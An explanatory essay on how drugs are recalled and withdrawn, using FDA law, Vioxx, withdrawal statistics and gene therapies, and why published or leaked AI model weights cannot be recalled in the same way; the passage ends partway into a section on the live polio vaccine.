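# Drug recall and AI model weights that cannot be taken back

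## What recall and withdrawal mean for a drug and for an AI model

Drug regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve medicines based on trials that usually enroll a few thousand people. Some harms appear only once far more people take the drug. When that happens, the manufacturer or the regulator can stop the supply, as Merck did with its painkiller Vioxx in 2004. AI developers face a similar uncertainty when they release a model, because users reliably find things that testers missed. Whether anyone can then stop the supply depends mostly on who holds the file that contains the model.

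A tablet is used up when a patient takes it, and each further dose requires another tablet from a manufacturer that a regulator can name and inspect. If production stops, the stock left in warehouses and homes is eventually used or expires, even if nobody collects it. Running an AI model doesn't change the file it is stored in, so the file does not wear out with use. Anyone who has the file can keep running the model without the developer, and can make identical copies using only some disk space and bandwidth.

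### The terms for drugs

The eCFR's *Title 21*, the online edition of the US federal rules on food and drugs, defines a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that the FDA considers illegal and against which it would take legal action, such as seizure. Correction includes repairing, relabeling or destroying the product, or monitoring patients, without moving the product elsewhere. The FDA grades recalls by hazard. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm to health. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III covers products unlikely to harm anyone.

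Each recall also has a strategy, which sets how far down the supply chain the recall reaches, whether the public needs a warning, and how thoroughly to check that the recall worked. All of this requires someone to send the recall letter to. The regulation calls these recipients consignees, meaning anyone who received, purchased or used the product.

"Withdrawal" has two meanings. In the FDA's vocabulary, a "market withdrawal" occurs when a firm removes or corrects a product over a minor violation or none at all, for example to rotate its stock. In ordinary usage, withdrawing a drug means ending its further supply, whether or not anyone recovers the units already sold. The ordinary sense is the useful one for a comparison with AI. The same FDA list of definitions omits suspension, which affects the permission to sell a drug rather than the goods themselves. The regulator temporarily halts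 the drug's approval or sale while it examines new evidence, and can later restore it.

A recall and a withdrawal don't always happen together. A contaminated batch calls for a recall, but the drug stays on sale. If the drug has an unacceptable side effect, it is withdrawn, and any stock left in pharmacies is usually recalled too.

### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well and responds in the way its developer wants. The finished weights are stored in one or more files. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Storing each weight in half a byte reduces the size to 35 gigabytes, with some loss of quality.

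To run the model, a person needs the weights, a fairly short program that specifies how to combine them, a table for converting text into numbers and back, and a computer with enough memory. The program converts the user's text into numbers and passes them through the model's layers, multiplying by the weights at each one. This produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The program picks a fragment, appends it to the text and starts again. No step in this loop changes the weights or requires a connection to the developer. The largest models need a rack of specialized chips, while small ones run on a laptop.

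With a **hosted model**, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls. Users send requests over the internet and get text back, but never receive the weights. ChatGPT and Claude work this way. To withdraw the model, the developer switches off the service or replaces the model behind it, and every user loses access at once. The nearest FDA term is probably "stock recovery", a firm's removal of a product that has not left its direct control. The match is imperfect because stock recovery applies only to goods that nobody has yet bought or used, while a hosted model may have had millions of users before its developer withdraws it.

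The developer of an **open-weight model** publishes its weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models. Whoever downloads them can run the model offline, share it, or fine-tune it, which means training it further to change how it behaves, at a small fraction of the original cost. The developer may know how many times people downloaded the file from a particular site, but not what happened to the copies.

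A **leaked model** is one whose weights have spread without the developer deciding to publish them. An intruder may have stolen them, or someone with legitimate access may have shared them in breach of the terms. The file works as well for a thief, who has no license, as for someone who downloads published weights, who usually has one.

In an intermediate arrangement, a developer can give its weights to a few companies under contract, for use on their own machines. Those companies are consignees in the drug regulator's sense, and the developer could write to each of them. Recall is therefore feasible when there is a short list of known holders who will do as they are asked. A developer whose weights have been published or stolen no longer has such a list.

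### "Recall" and "withdrawal" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already applies the vocabulary of product recall to AI, and its *Article 3* defines both recall and withdrawal. Under point 16, a recall is any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after deployers have received it. Deployers are those who use a system under their own authority. Under point 17, a withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The 2026 amendments changed other parts of the article but neither of these definitions.

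Both definitions concern AI systems. Provisions meant to cover models as well mention them explicitly. A "provider", for example, is someone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model. Point 63 describes a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own applications. A chatbot is a system, and the weights inside it are part of the model. Read literally, neither definition covers a weights file. The terms must still have some meaning for models, because another article of the Act lets the European Commission request the recall of one.

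It is not obvious what recall could mean for model weights. A machine or a box of tablets can be returned, but a person who sends a weights file back to its developer still has it unless they also delete it, which the developer has no good way to check. Taking a model out of service is more realistic when the user is a known organization that obeys the law. For example, a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can shut it down on request. Disabling the use of a model requires a switch that somebody other than the user can reach, which a hosted service has but a file on a disconnected computer lacks.

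The word "deployers" narrows recall further. Point 4 excludes anyone who uses an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity, so recall does not cover a hobbyist with a downloaded model at home. Withdrawal fits a weights file somewhat better, since a developer can take down its download page and a hosting site can delete its copy. But point 10 ties "making available on the market" to commercial activity, whether paid or free, so a private person who reposts the file for no business reason may well fall outside that definition.

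An order to delete every copy of a model would count as a recall under point 16 even if hardly anyone complied, because the definition only requires that the measure aim at the result. Drug recalls can also fall short of their aim, but a drug company can measure the shortfall because it knows roughly how many packs it shipped and can count how many came back. Nobody can calculate what share of the copies of a weights file has been recovered, because nobody knows how many exist.

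### The case for drug-style approval

People have repeatedly proposed regulating AI the way governments regulate medicines. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) collects several of these proposals, including Andrew Tutt's article "An FDA for Algorithms" and Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an agency that would license the most capable systems and could revoke those licenses.

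The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper that draws on interviews with 20 experts, worked the idea out in detail for "foundation models", general-purpose models such as GPT-4 on which other companies build products. The institute compared these models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices and judged them at least as complex, more novel, and potentially as dangerous. It also noted that a fault in one model spreads to everything built on it. It recommended requiring approval before a model reaches the market, with the burden of proof on the developer, partly because a company that cannot sell until the regulator is satisfied has a strong motive to produce evidence of safety, and the regulator learns from every application it reviews.

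In 1938, Congress began requiring review of drugs before sale, a year after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with an untested toxic solvent, killed more than 100 people. The institute cited this history in urging AI regulators not to wait for a similar disaster.

Under the same paper's proposal, regulators could also compel developers, the companies that use their models, and hosting sites to restrict, suspend or retire a model if harm, misuse or a leak came to light. Like drug regulation, the proposal combined review before release with correction afterwards, but the institute conceded that correction would be much weaker than review. It acknowledged a "limited possibility for recall" once risks have spread, and expected that hosting sites would sometimes be unable to take down a harmful model.

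Drugs have the same imbalance, according to the AI Now Institute. It found that the FDA's power peaks before approval, when a company needs the agency's consent to sell its product, and drops significantly once the product is on sale. On this view, pre-market approval is the part of the system most worth copying. But the institute doubted that such approval would fit general-purpose models, because nobody can list in advance all the harms such a model might do. It thought FDA-style review best suits finished applications with a definite use. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because publishing the weights releases the general-purpose model itself, for every use at once.

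Kevin Hassett, director of the US National Economic Council, was still making the comparison in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quoted him on a possible order under which AI systems would be released once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". The order President Trump signed on June 2 was much weaker. It lets the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, Fortune (2026) reported, but the review is voluntary, unlike the FDA's review of drugs. An earlier version allowed up to 90 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

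Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, wants AI to go through a compulsory process like FDA approval. In Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, he says convincing the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work and calls a similar process the very least that AI should have. He also cites thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects. In a Guardian interview reported by Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he argued that releasing the drug and suing the company later was the wrong way to handle it. He thinks the big technology companies are now asking for the same treatment.

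### The objection that a model cannot be recalled

In *You can't recall AI like a defective drug*, a March 2026 Fast Company column, the business author Faisal Hoque argues that drug regulation is the wrong template for AI. In his account, it works because drugs are expensive to develop, physical, and slow to reach the market. He puts the average cost of bringing one to market at $1.1 billion, which keeps the number of companies small enough to watch, while people can fine-tune a capable AI model on consumer hardware. Drug trials take years, but Anthropic shipped two major versions of Claude within ten weeks, so a model reviewed on the pharmaceutical timetable would be obsolete before the review ended. Drugs also need factories and shipping, whereas anyone can copy released weights exactly and send them across borders at effectively no cost, and he writes that a model cannot be taken back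 once it is released.

Only the point about copying concerns recall, and it holds for weights that have left the developer's control but not for hosted models. Sutcliffe (2023), in *Large language models don’t need a pause on research*, called for an immediate "product recall" of large language models and gave ChatGPT and Bard as examples. Both were hosted services that OpenAI and Google could have switched off the same day.

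Hoque has a reply, which is that hosting did not stop three Chinese AI companies from extracting some of what Claude could do. Anthropic disclosed that the companies had used 24,000 accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so that they could train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. But distillation produces a different model and leaves the original weights with Anthropic. Anthropic could therefore still withdraw Claude, though not the models that others had trained on its answers.

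His other two points look weaker given that released models can be copied. Fine-tuning on consumer hardware is cheap because somebody else has already paid for the original training and published the result, so the low barrier to entry is partly a consequence of earlier releases. The speed of development is a good argument against reviews that last for years, but hardly against a month-long review. Obsolescence is also no substitute for a recall, because anyone who has the file can keep running an outdated model, including people who want it for the ability that caused concern when it was released.

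Hoque grants that testing before deployment catches real errors, but he argues that "test, deploy, monitor" gives companies a false sense of coverage because the last step assumes that they can pull the product back. He would prefer an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. But his argument about copying counts only against relying on correction after release, and gives no reason to drop review before release. If anything, it makes that review more important, because a regulator who can reverse an approval can reasonably grant it on weaker evidence than one who cannot.

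## How a drug is taken off the market

Reversing a drug's approval helps only if the regulator learns of the harm in time and the supply then stops. Stopping the supply is the easier part, because a company can halt shipments and write to its wholesalers within days. It has usually taken years to notice that a drug is hurting people and to become sure enough to act.

### From the first report to the returned stock

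The process begins when a doctor suspects that a new medicine has made a patient ill and reports the case to the manufacturer or the regulator, or describes it in a medical journal. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) examined 95 drugs that companies or regulators had withdrawn at least partly because of deaths. Physicians supplied 76 percent of the published reports of those deaths, and only two reports came from clinical trials.

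One report proves little, since people who take medicines are often ill already. Analysts at the company or the regulator therefore look for a signal, a pattern of reports that is hard to explain by chance or by the patients' other illnesses. Five heart attacks among elderly patients would not be enough, but five cases of a rare liver failure in healthy young adults might be.

Researchers then have to test the signal. They can search medical records to see whether people who took the drug had the event more often than similar people who did not, or they can run a randomized trial, but often nobody does either. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a check on 63 suspected reactions that five medical journals had described in 1997. Researchers had never examined 52 of them further, and controlled studies supported the suspected link for only three.

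Instead of removing a drug, a regulator can require a new warning on the label, rule out the drug for certain patients, or make the company write to doctors. Regulators can choose differently on much the same evidence. After the diabetes drug troglitazone caused fatal liver damage, it came off the market in the UK, while in the US its label changed to require closer monitoring of patients' livers.

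Under eCFR's *Recall communications*, a company that decides on a recall is responsible for promptly notifying its direct accounts, meaning the customers it supplied itself. These are mostly wholesalers, who have to pass the notice on to the pharmacies they supplied. Under the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual*, the notice should give the product's name, strength and lot numbers, the reason for the recall, the hazard, and instructions for handling the stock. It should come with a prepaid card for reporting how much of the product the recipient has, even if it has none. A mention in a monthly sales bulletin or a recorded phone message does not count as adequate notice.

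The danger partly determines how far down the supply chain a recall notice goes. A Class I recall may reach patients, a Class II recall usually stops at pharmacies and shops, and a Class III recall usually stops at wholesalers. FDA staff are supposed to file an alert within one working day of learning about a recall and getting the basic facts. A medical committee normally has two working days to judge the hazard while the product is still in distribution.

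Afterwards the company checks whether the notice worked. The regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, sets five levels of checking, which include contacting every recipient, 10 percent of them, 2 percent or none. The FDA also runs its own checks. According to FindLaw's *Food and Drug Administration Recall Policies*, in a Class I recall the agency verifies that the company has recovered or reconditioned each defective product, while a Class III recall may get only a spot check.

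The company's checks establish whether recipients got the notice and acted on it, but they do not measure the share of tablets that came back. The company can estimate that share from the reply cards, though the result is hard to interpret because patients may have taken most of the missing tablets before the recall began. A low return rate could mean that pharmacies ignored the notice, or that every pharmacy acted on it but the batch was old and little of it was left.

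In the last step, doctors prescribe something else to patients who relied on the drug. If no good alternative exists, removing the drug is itself harmful, so FDA staff must also consider whether a recall would cause a shortage.

### What the FDA can order and what it can only request

Ending a drug's approval and recalling its stock are separate legal acts, and the FDA's powers over them differ.

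The government's stronger power is to withdraw a drug's approval. Under section 505 of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), nobody may ship a new drug across state lines without an approval in effect. Section 505(e) sets out when the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA, must withdraw that approval. One ground is evidence that the drug is unsafe under the conditions for which the agency approved it. Another is new evidence which, taken together with the old, means the drug "is not shown to be safe". The second ground is easier to meet because the government has to show only that the evidence no longer establishes safety, not that the drug causes harm. The Secretary must also withdraw approval if there is no substantial evidence that the drug works, or if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact.

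The company has a right to notice and a hearing first, which takes time. In an emergency, the Secretary can declare an "imminent hazard to the public health" and suspend the approval at once, with an expedited hearing afterwards. The law forbids the Secretary to delegate this power, so the FDA cannot use it by itself.

A finding against one drug can also affect its copies. Under eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, the FDA notifies, where appropriate, other companies that make or distribute identical or similar drugs. The Act bars the FDA from approving a new generic version once the original has lost its approval for safety reasons.

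Recalls work differently. For most drugs the FDA can only ask. The FDA manual, in its July 2021 version, lists the products for which the agency can go further:

| Product | FDA's recall power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Most drugs | Request only | Usually an urgent hazard, with evidence strong enough for seizure or an injunction |
| Controlled substances, such as opioids | Order sellers to stop distribution, then add a recall | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
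| Biological products, such as vaccines | Order the recall of a batch or lot | Imminent or substantial hazard to public health |
| Medical devices | Order a recall | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| Food other than infant formula | Order a recall | Adulteration or certain labeling faults, with a reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| Infant formula | Manufacturer must recall | FDA finds that adulterated or misbranded formula is a risk to health |
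| Tobacco products | Order sellers to stop distribution, then add a recall | An unusual defect likely to cause serious harm or death |

The FDA can order a company to recall a defective cigarette, but not an ordinary blood pressure pill. Brennan (2017), in *House Bill Seeks to Add Mandatory Drug Recall Authority to FDA’s Arsenal*, reported that the agency had confirmed it could not order drug recalls, and noted that some companies can refuse its requests. Patrizia Cavazzoni, then head of the FDA's drug center, later told a House hearing the same thing, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group that campaigns against reliance on foreign manufacturers. Representative Frank Pallone had asked her about contaminated eye drops from India that had blinded patients and killed one.

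In March 2026, the FDA still had no general power to order drug recalls. A bill introduced that month in the US House of Representatives, the *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, would grant that power by replacing "controlled substance" with "drug" throughout the section on controlled substances. This change would be unnecessary if the FDA could already order these recalls. The House referred the bill to committee the day it was introduced.

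This probably matters less in practice than the table suggests, because companies have good reason not to refuse. Before it formally requests a recall, the FDA generally has enough evidence to seek a court injunction or seize the goods. Its staff prepare two versions of the public statement, one for a company that agrees and one for a company that refuses. The agency can also ask a company to give up its right to a hearing, let the approval lapse and remove the drug voluntarily. If the company agrees, the published notice includes both its view of the reasons and the agency's. In September 2025, for example, Intercept Pharmaceuticals announced that it would withdraw Ocaliva, its drug for a rare liver disease, from the US market at the FDA's request.

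Voluntary removal depends on the company having a reputation and other products to protect. It is harder to get from a small foreign supplier with little to lose in the US. If the responsible firm has gone out of business, FDA staff may have to warn the public or send the recall letters themselves.

### Why harms surface late

Most of the delay comes before any of these powers matter, and some of it is unavoidable. Suppose a drug causes an injury in a fraction p of patients, and nothing else causes that injury. The chance that none of n patients is injured is (1 − p)ⁿ. A trial with no injuries can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only values of p for which this chance is below 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the trial can rule out only injury rates above about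 3/n.

If a side effect doesn't appear in a trial, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of patients, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A trial in which 3,000 people take a drug without a case of liver failure therefore can't exclude a risk of just under 1 in 1,000, which would mean nearly 10,000 cases if 10 million people later took the drug. To exclude a risk of 1 in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 patients without a case, and to exclude 1 in 100,000 it would need 300,000.

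Harm is easier to detect when a single case is enough to implicate the drug, but many drug injuries look exactly like common diseases. When a patient in a trial has a heart attack, nobody can tell from that case alone whether the drug caused it, so researchers have to compare totals between groups. Detecting a rise from 20 heart attacks per 1,000 people to 25 takes far more patients than detecting a condition that otherwise hardly ever occurs.

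Trials are also short, while some harms take years to develop, and participants tend to be healthier than later users. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) describes benfluorex, approved in 1976 as an additional treatment for obese patients with diabetes. Reports of damaged heart valves began to appear 27 years later, in 2003, and the drug stayed on sale until 2009. Researchers have attributed more than 3,000 hospital admissions and at least 1,300 deaths to it in France alone.

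Regulators could demand much bigger and longer trials, but patients would then wait longer for drugs that work. Regulators accept smaller trials partly because they can withdraw approval later. The years after approval therefore become part of the test, with ordinary patients as the subjects, and how well this works depends on how closely companies and regulators watch the results.

### Vioxx

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, belongs to a group of painkillers designed to cause less stomach damage. Older anti-inflammatory drugs such as naproxen can cause ulcers and bleeding because they block two related enzymes, one involved in inflammation and another that helps protect the stomach lining. Rofecoxib mainly blocks the enzyme involved in inflammation. The FDA approved it in May 1999.

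The first serious warning came within a year. In the VIGOR trial, Merck gave about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either naproxen or a high daily dose of rofecoxib (50 milligrams). Patients on rofecoxib had fewer serious stomach problems, as Merck had hoped. But about 0.4 percent of them had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of the patients on naproxen.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so this difference could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. Merck favored the second explanation, which implied that rofecoxib was harmless to the heart. In April 2002 the FDA approved a new label that described the VIGOR results, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

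The argument ended with APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib stopped polyps from growing back in the large bowel. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the trial's final analysis, reports that 2,587 patients who had previously had such polyps were enrolled, and that they were to take either 25 milligrams of rofecoxib a day or a placebo for three years. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* reports that an interim look at the data showed almost twice as many cardiovascular events on rofecoxib as on the placebo, or about 16 extra events for every 1,000 patients over up to three years. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004.

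That decision was based on only about 20 extra events, or 16 per 1,000 among the roughly 1,300 patients taking the drug. If the extra events had occurred at an even rate, a six-month trial of the same size would have produced three or four, few enough that chance variation could easily hide them.

Across the population, the same excess harm was very large. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large California health plan, for adults who took anti-inflammatory drugs between 1999 and 2001. They compared the drugs taken by patients who had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease with those taken by similar patients who had not. At doses above 25 milligrams, rofecoxib was associated with roughly three times the risk. The patients who took rofecoxib may have differed from the others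 in ways the records don't show, but APPROVe, which assigned patients at random, found the same kind of harm.

Graham, who worked in the FDA's own drug safety office, and his colleagues also estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US while it was on sale. They combined the increase in risk found in the randomized trials of rofecoxib with background heart attack rates and the number of US prescriptions, rather than scaling up from the Kaiser patients, so an error in any of the three would affect the total. If the estimate is about right, Vioxx caused an average of about 1,400 to 2,200 serious cases in each of the 64 months it was on the US market, which gives some idea of the harm caused by each month's delay.

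Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) argued in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* that Merck and the regulators should have taken the drug off the market several years earlier. They combined the randomized trials in order of completion, recalculating the risk with each addition. By their calculation, the trials completed by the end of 2000 already showed that patients on rofecoxib had more than twice the heart attack risk of the comparison groups. They also reviewed the observational studies of naproxen and found that it lowered the risk by only about 14 percent, far too little to explain the VIGOR result.

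One weakness in the case made by Jüni and colleagues is the breakdown by comparison group, which was reproduced in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for family doctors. Across all trials the relative risk of heart attack was 2.24, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.24 to 4.02. It was 2.93 in the comparisons with naproxen but 1.04, or practically no difference, in the comparisons with placebo. That looks like what we would expect if Merck's explanation were right. Jüni and colleagues could reply that the gap between the groups was well within what chance would produce (P = 0.41), and that the interval for the placebo trials ran from 0.34 to 3.12, which is wide enough to include a tripling of risk. Both replies are correct, but they show that the published placebo trials had too few heart attacks to settle the question.

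A later analysis addressed that objection by excluding naproxen. Joseph Ross and colleagues pooled all 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials completed before September 2004, published or not, with 20,152 participants (Medical Xpress, 2009). By December 2000, 21 of the trials had finished, and patients on rofecoxib already showed a higher risk of death or clot-related events. The difference was statistically significant by June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. The estimated increase in risk was 39 percent by April 2002, when the label changed, and 43 percent by September 2004, according to HealthDay.

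Ross and his coauthors had all worked as consultants for people suing Merck, as HealthDay noted. Recalculating a result after every new trial also gives it more chances to cross the significance threshold by luck. Still, the estimate hardly moved after 2002, and a lucky early result would probably have shifted. The evidence in 2001 was enough to justify a strong warning, a trial designed to answer the question, or a suspension until it was answered, though perhaps not enough to prove that Vioxx caused heart attacks. Merck held the unpublished data, and neither the company nor the regulators were combining the results as they arrived.

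### The record of 462 withdrawals

Vioxx was unusual in that randomized trials led to its withdrawal. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) collected every prescription medicine they could find that a company or regulator had withdrawn for safety reasons between 1953 and 2013. They excluded products withdrawn for commercial reasons or because of contamination. The best evidence of harm available before a drug's first withdrawal was case reports, which describe individual patients, in 330 of the 462 cases (71 percent), randomized trials in 27 and systematic reviews in six.

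The standard of evidence for withdrawing a drug has risen. Case reports were the basis for 85 percent of withdrawals of drugs launched in the 1950s, 64 percent for those launched in the 1990s and 35 percent for those launched from 2000 on, although the last figure rests on only 26 drugs.

Regulators who waited for a trial before withdrawing a drug would often have waited for a study that nobody was planning to run. Some drugs withdrawn because of case reports may not have caused the reported harm, in which case patients lost a useful treatment, but regulators can correct a mistaken withdrawal. Sweden withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974, allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. Acting on a strong suspicion is less risky when the decision can be reversed in both directions.

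Among withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to withdrawal was ten years. The median time from launch to the first published report of the adverse reaction was four years, and from that report to the first withdrawal anywhere it was three. (Medians of separate intervals need not add up to the median of the whole.) First reports have tended to come sooner for newer drugs, but Onakpoya and colleagues found that earlier reports did not lead to correspondingly faster action, so better detection alone will not remove the delay.

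Reported deaths did not reliably speed up withdrawal either. In their study of the 95 drugs linked to deaths, the same three researchers looked at 81 that had gone on sale after 1950. Companies or regulators withdrew 38 percent of these within a year of the first reported death, but 47 percent stayed on sale for more than two years. The interval between the first reported death and withdrawal had not consistently shortened in 60 years. It was longest for deaths from overdoses, averaging 13 years, compared with four for deaths at normal doses, perhaps because it is easy to blame an overdose on the patient.

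These figures probably make the system look better than it is. Both studies cover only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so the average delay leaves out harmful drugs that are still on sale everywhere.

Withdrawals also tend to be national rather than worldwide. Only 43 of the 462 products, about 9 percent, came off the market worldwide, and 179 did so in just one country. Some of this is harmless, because many drugs were never sold everywhere. The smaller study gives clearer evidence of a problem, since at least 16 of the 95 drugs linked to deaths were still on sale in some countries after at least two other countries had withdrawn them.

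Poorer countries are the most exposed to drugs withdrawn elsewhere. In the larger review, 309 products had been withdrawn somewhere in Europe and 63 in Africa. The World Health Organization judged that only 4 percent of African countries had even moderately developed systems for monitoring drug safety. A national regulator can remove a drug from its own country's pharmacies, but not from those of a neighboring country that considers the drug cheap and good enough.

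### Why an imperfect recall still works

Evidence from several drugs suggests that withdrawal can reduce harm despite late detection, voluntary recalls and uneven coverage between countries. Aminorex, an appetite suppressant launched in 1962, was associated with an epidemic of primary pulmonary hypertension, a deadly lung disease. The epidemic ended in 1972, following the drug's withdrawal. Asthma deaths in New Zealand fell markedly after the withdrawal of the inhaled drug fenoterol, and a severe muscle and blood disorder became much rarer after L-tryptophan left the market in 1989. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have contributed, but a similar pattern followed the withdrawal of three quite different products.

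A drug can be taken off the market without collecting every tablet. Usually only a few factories make each drug, and once they stop, the remaining supply can only shrink. Batch numbers let wholesalers and pharmacists remove only the affected boxes. Patients on a prescription drug also need a doctor's signature each time they run out, so even if a pharmacy overlooks a box, a doctor who has heard about the withdrawal is unlikely to prescribe it.

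The packs that a recall misses can do only limited harm, because patients use them up or they expire. Suppose that three months' supply of Vioxx was in the distribution chain and in people's homes when Merck withdrew it, and that the recall recovered only half, leaving six weeks' supply. At the average rate from Graham's estimate, that stock could have caused some 2,000 to 3,300 further cases if patients had taken all of it. This would have been a serious failure, but continued sales would have caused about as many cases every six weeks. Delays in the earlier steps did much more harm than an incomplete recall could have done.

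The same reasoning fails for the few medical products that persist or multiply in the body, such as gene therapies and live vaccines, and for anything that people can copy without a factory.

Withdrawing even an ordinary tablet only limits future harm. Patients whose heart valves benfluorex had scarred still had the damage after sales ended in 2009. Nearly all of the heart attacks in Graham's estimate had happened by the time Merck stopped selling Vioxx.

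## Medical products that cannot be taken back

Unlike a tablet, a gene therapy keeps acting as long as the altered cells live, and the virus in a live vaccine can spread to unvaccinated people. Regulators have approved both kinds of product.

### Gene therapy after a single dose

A gene therapy puts a working gene into a patient's cells. The carrier, called a vector, is usually a virus stripped of its disease-causing parts. Some vectors, including those made from lentiviruses, insert the gene into the cell's DNA, so all the cell's descendants inherit it. The effect can last a lifetime, but nobody controls exactly where the gene lands. If it lands next to a gene that drives cell growth, it can switch that gene on, and the cell may eventually turn cancerous. Vectors made from adeno-associated virus (AAV) mostly do not insert the gene into the patient's DNA, but the treated cells can still make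 the new protein for years.

Early gene therapy trials in France and the UK revealed the cancer risk. Doctors treated children who had a severe inherited immune deficiency, and years later a significant number of them developed a leukemia-like disease, which experts traced to the DNA of the vector that delivered the gene. One child died. Developers have since redesigned their vectors to be less likely to activate neighboring genes.

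The FDA's *Long Term Follow-Up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020) advises companies to follow trial participants for 15 years if the vector inserts itself into DNA. It recommends up to 15 years for genome editing and for viruses that can lie dormant, such as herpes, and up to five years for adeno-associated virus (AAV). If animal tests show that a product disappears from the body, follow-up may be unnecessary.

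A doctor or nurse should examine each participant every year for the first five years. After that, a yearly phone call or questionnaire can be enough. For vectors that insert themselves into a cell's DNA, the company should also test the blood for the vector's DNA at least every six months for five years and then yearly. If a large share of the cells carry the gene at the same spot, they probably descend from one cell and are outgrowing the rest, which can be an early step toward cancer. The company should then repeat the test within three months and check whether that spot lies near a known cancer gene.

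The guidance is not binding, but the FDA can enforce much of it indirectly. Pink Sheet's *Gene Therapies Need Long-Term Follow-Up Plan From Outset Or Risk Clinical Hold*, which covered an earlier draft of the guidance, reported that the agency would not let a trial start without a follow-up plan if it considered one necessary. Follow-up can't remove the gene. At best, it helps doctors catch a cancer earlier and gives later patients a more accurate warning.

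### Skysona

Skysona treats cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the insulation around nerve fibers in the brains of young boys. Doctors collect a boy's blood-forming stem cells, add a working gene with a lentiviral vector, and return the cells to his body. The FDA approved Skysona in September 2022 and required a 15-year safety study. The approval came under the agency's accelerated pathway, which lets a company sell a product on early signs of benefit while it gathers firmer evidence.

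When the FDA approved Skysona, 3 of the 67 boys in its trials (4 percent) had developed a blood cancer. By July 2025, 10 of the same 67 boys (15 percent) had developed one, according to the FDA (2025). The estimate rose because more time had passed, so a larger trial of the same length would also have missed the later cancers. The longest known delay between treatment and diagnosis grew too. BioSpace's *Bluebird’s Gene Therapy Skysona Under FDA Safety Probe for Hematologic Malignancies*, which covered the investigation the FDA opened in November 2024, reported delays of 14 to 92 months. By summer 2025 the longest was ten years.

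Ending sales would have spared boys who had not yet had the treatment, but it could not have helped those who had. Treated boys need monitoring for life, with blood counts at least every three months. Nine of the ten boys with cancer received a transplant of blood-forming cells from a donor. This is perhaps the nearest thing to a recall, since it replaces the patient's own blood-forming cells, including the modified ones, but it is dangerous and does not always work. One of the ten died of causes related to his cancer treatment, and another's disease came back.

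The FDA left Skysona on the market but restricted it to boys without a matched donor. A donor transplant can also treat the brain disease, so boys who have a donor can avoid Skysona's cancer risk.

Halting supply was more useful with Elevidys, which treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, with a single infusion of an AAV vector. In July 2025 the FDA linked three deaths from liver failure to Elevidys or to experimental therapies that used the same type of AAV. Two of the patients were children with Duchenne who could not walk, and the third was an adult in a trial for another muscle disease, according to AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025). The manufacturer, Sarepta (2025), objected that the adult had received a different product at a different dose. It refused the FDA's request to stop all shipments, then paused them a few days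 later.

In November 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Elevidys for patients who cannot walk. Epocrates' *FDA adds boxed warning to Elevidys, limits use to ambulatory DMD patients* (2025) reports that the agency also required weekly liver tests for three months after each infusion. The two children's deaths and another serious liver injury had all come within two months of treatment. Most people who had received Elevidys earlier were therefore probably past the period of greatest risk for liver injury, and halting shipments could prevent most future cases. Skysona patients, by contrast, may fall ill a decade after the last shipment.

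### A vaccine that spreads

The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened poliovirus. The virus multiplies in a child's gut, the child sheds it in stool, and other children can catch it, especially where sanitation is poor. This spread immunizes some children whom health workers never reached. But the virus mutates as it multiplies and can regain the ability to paralyze.

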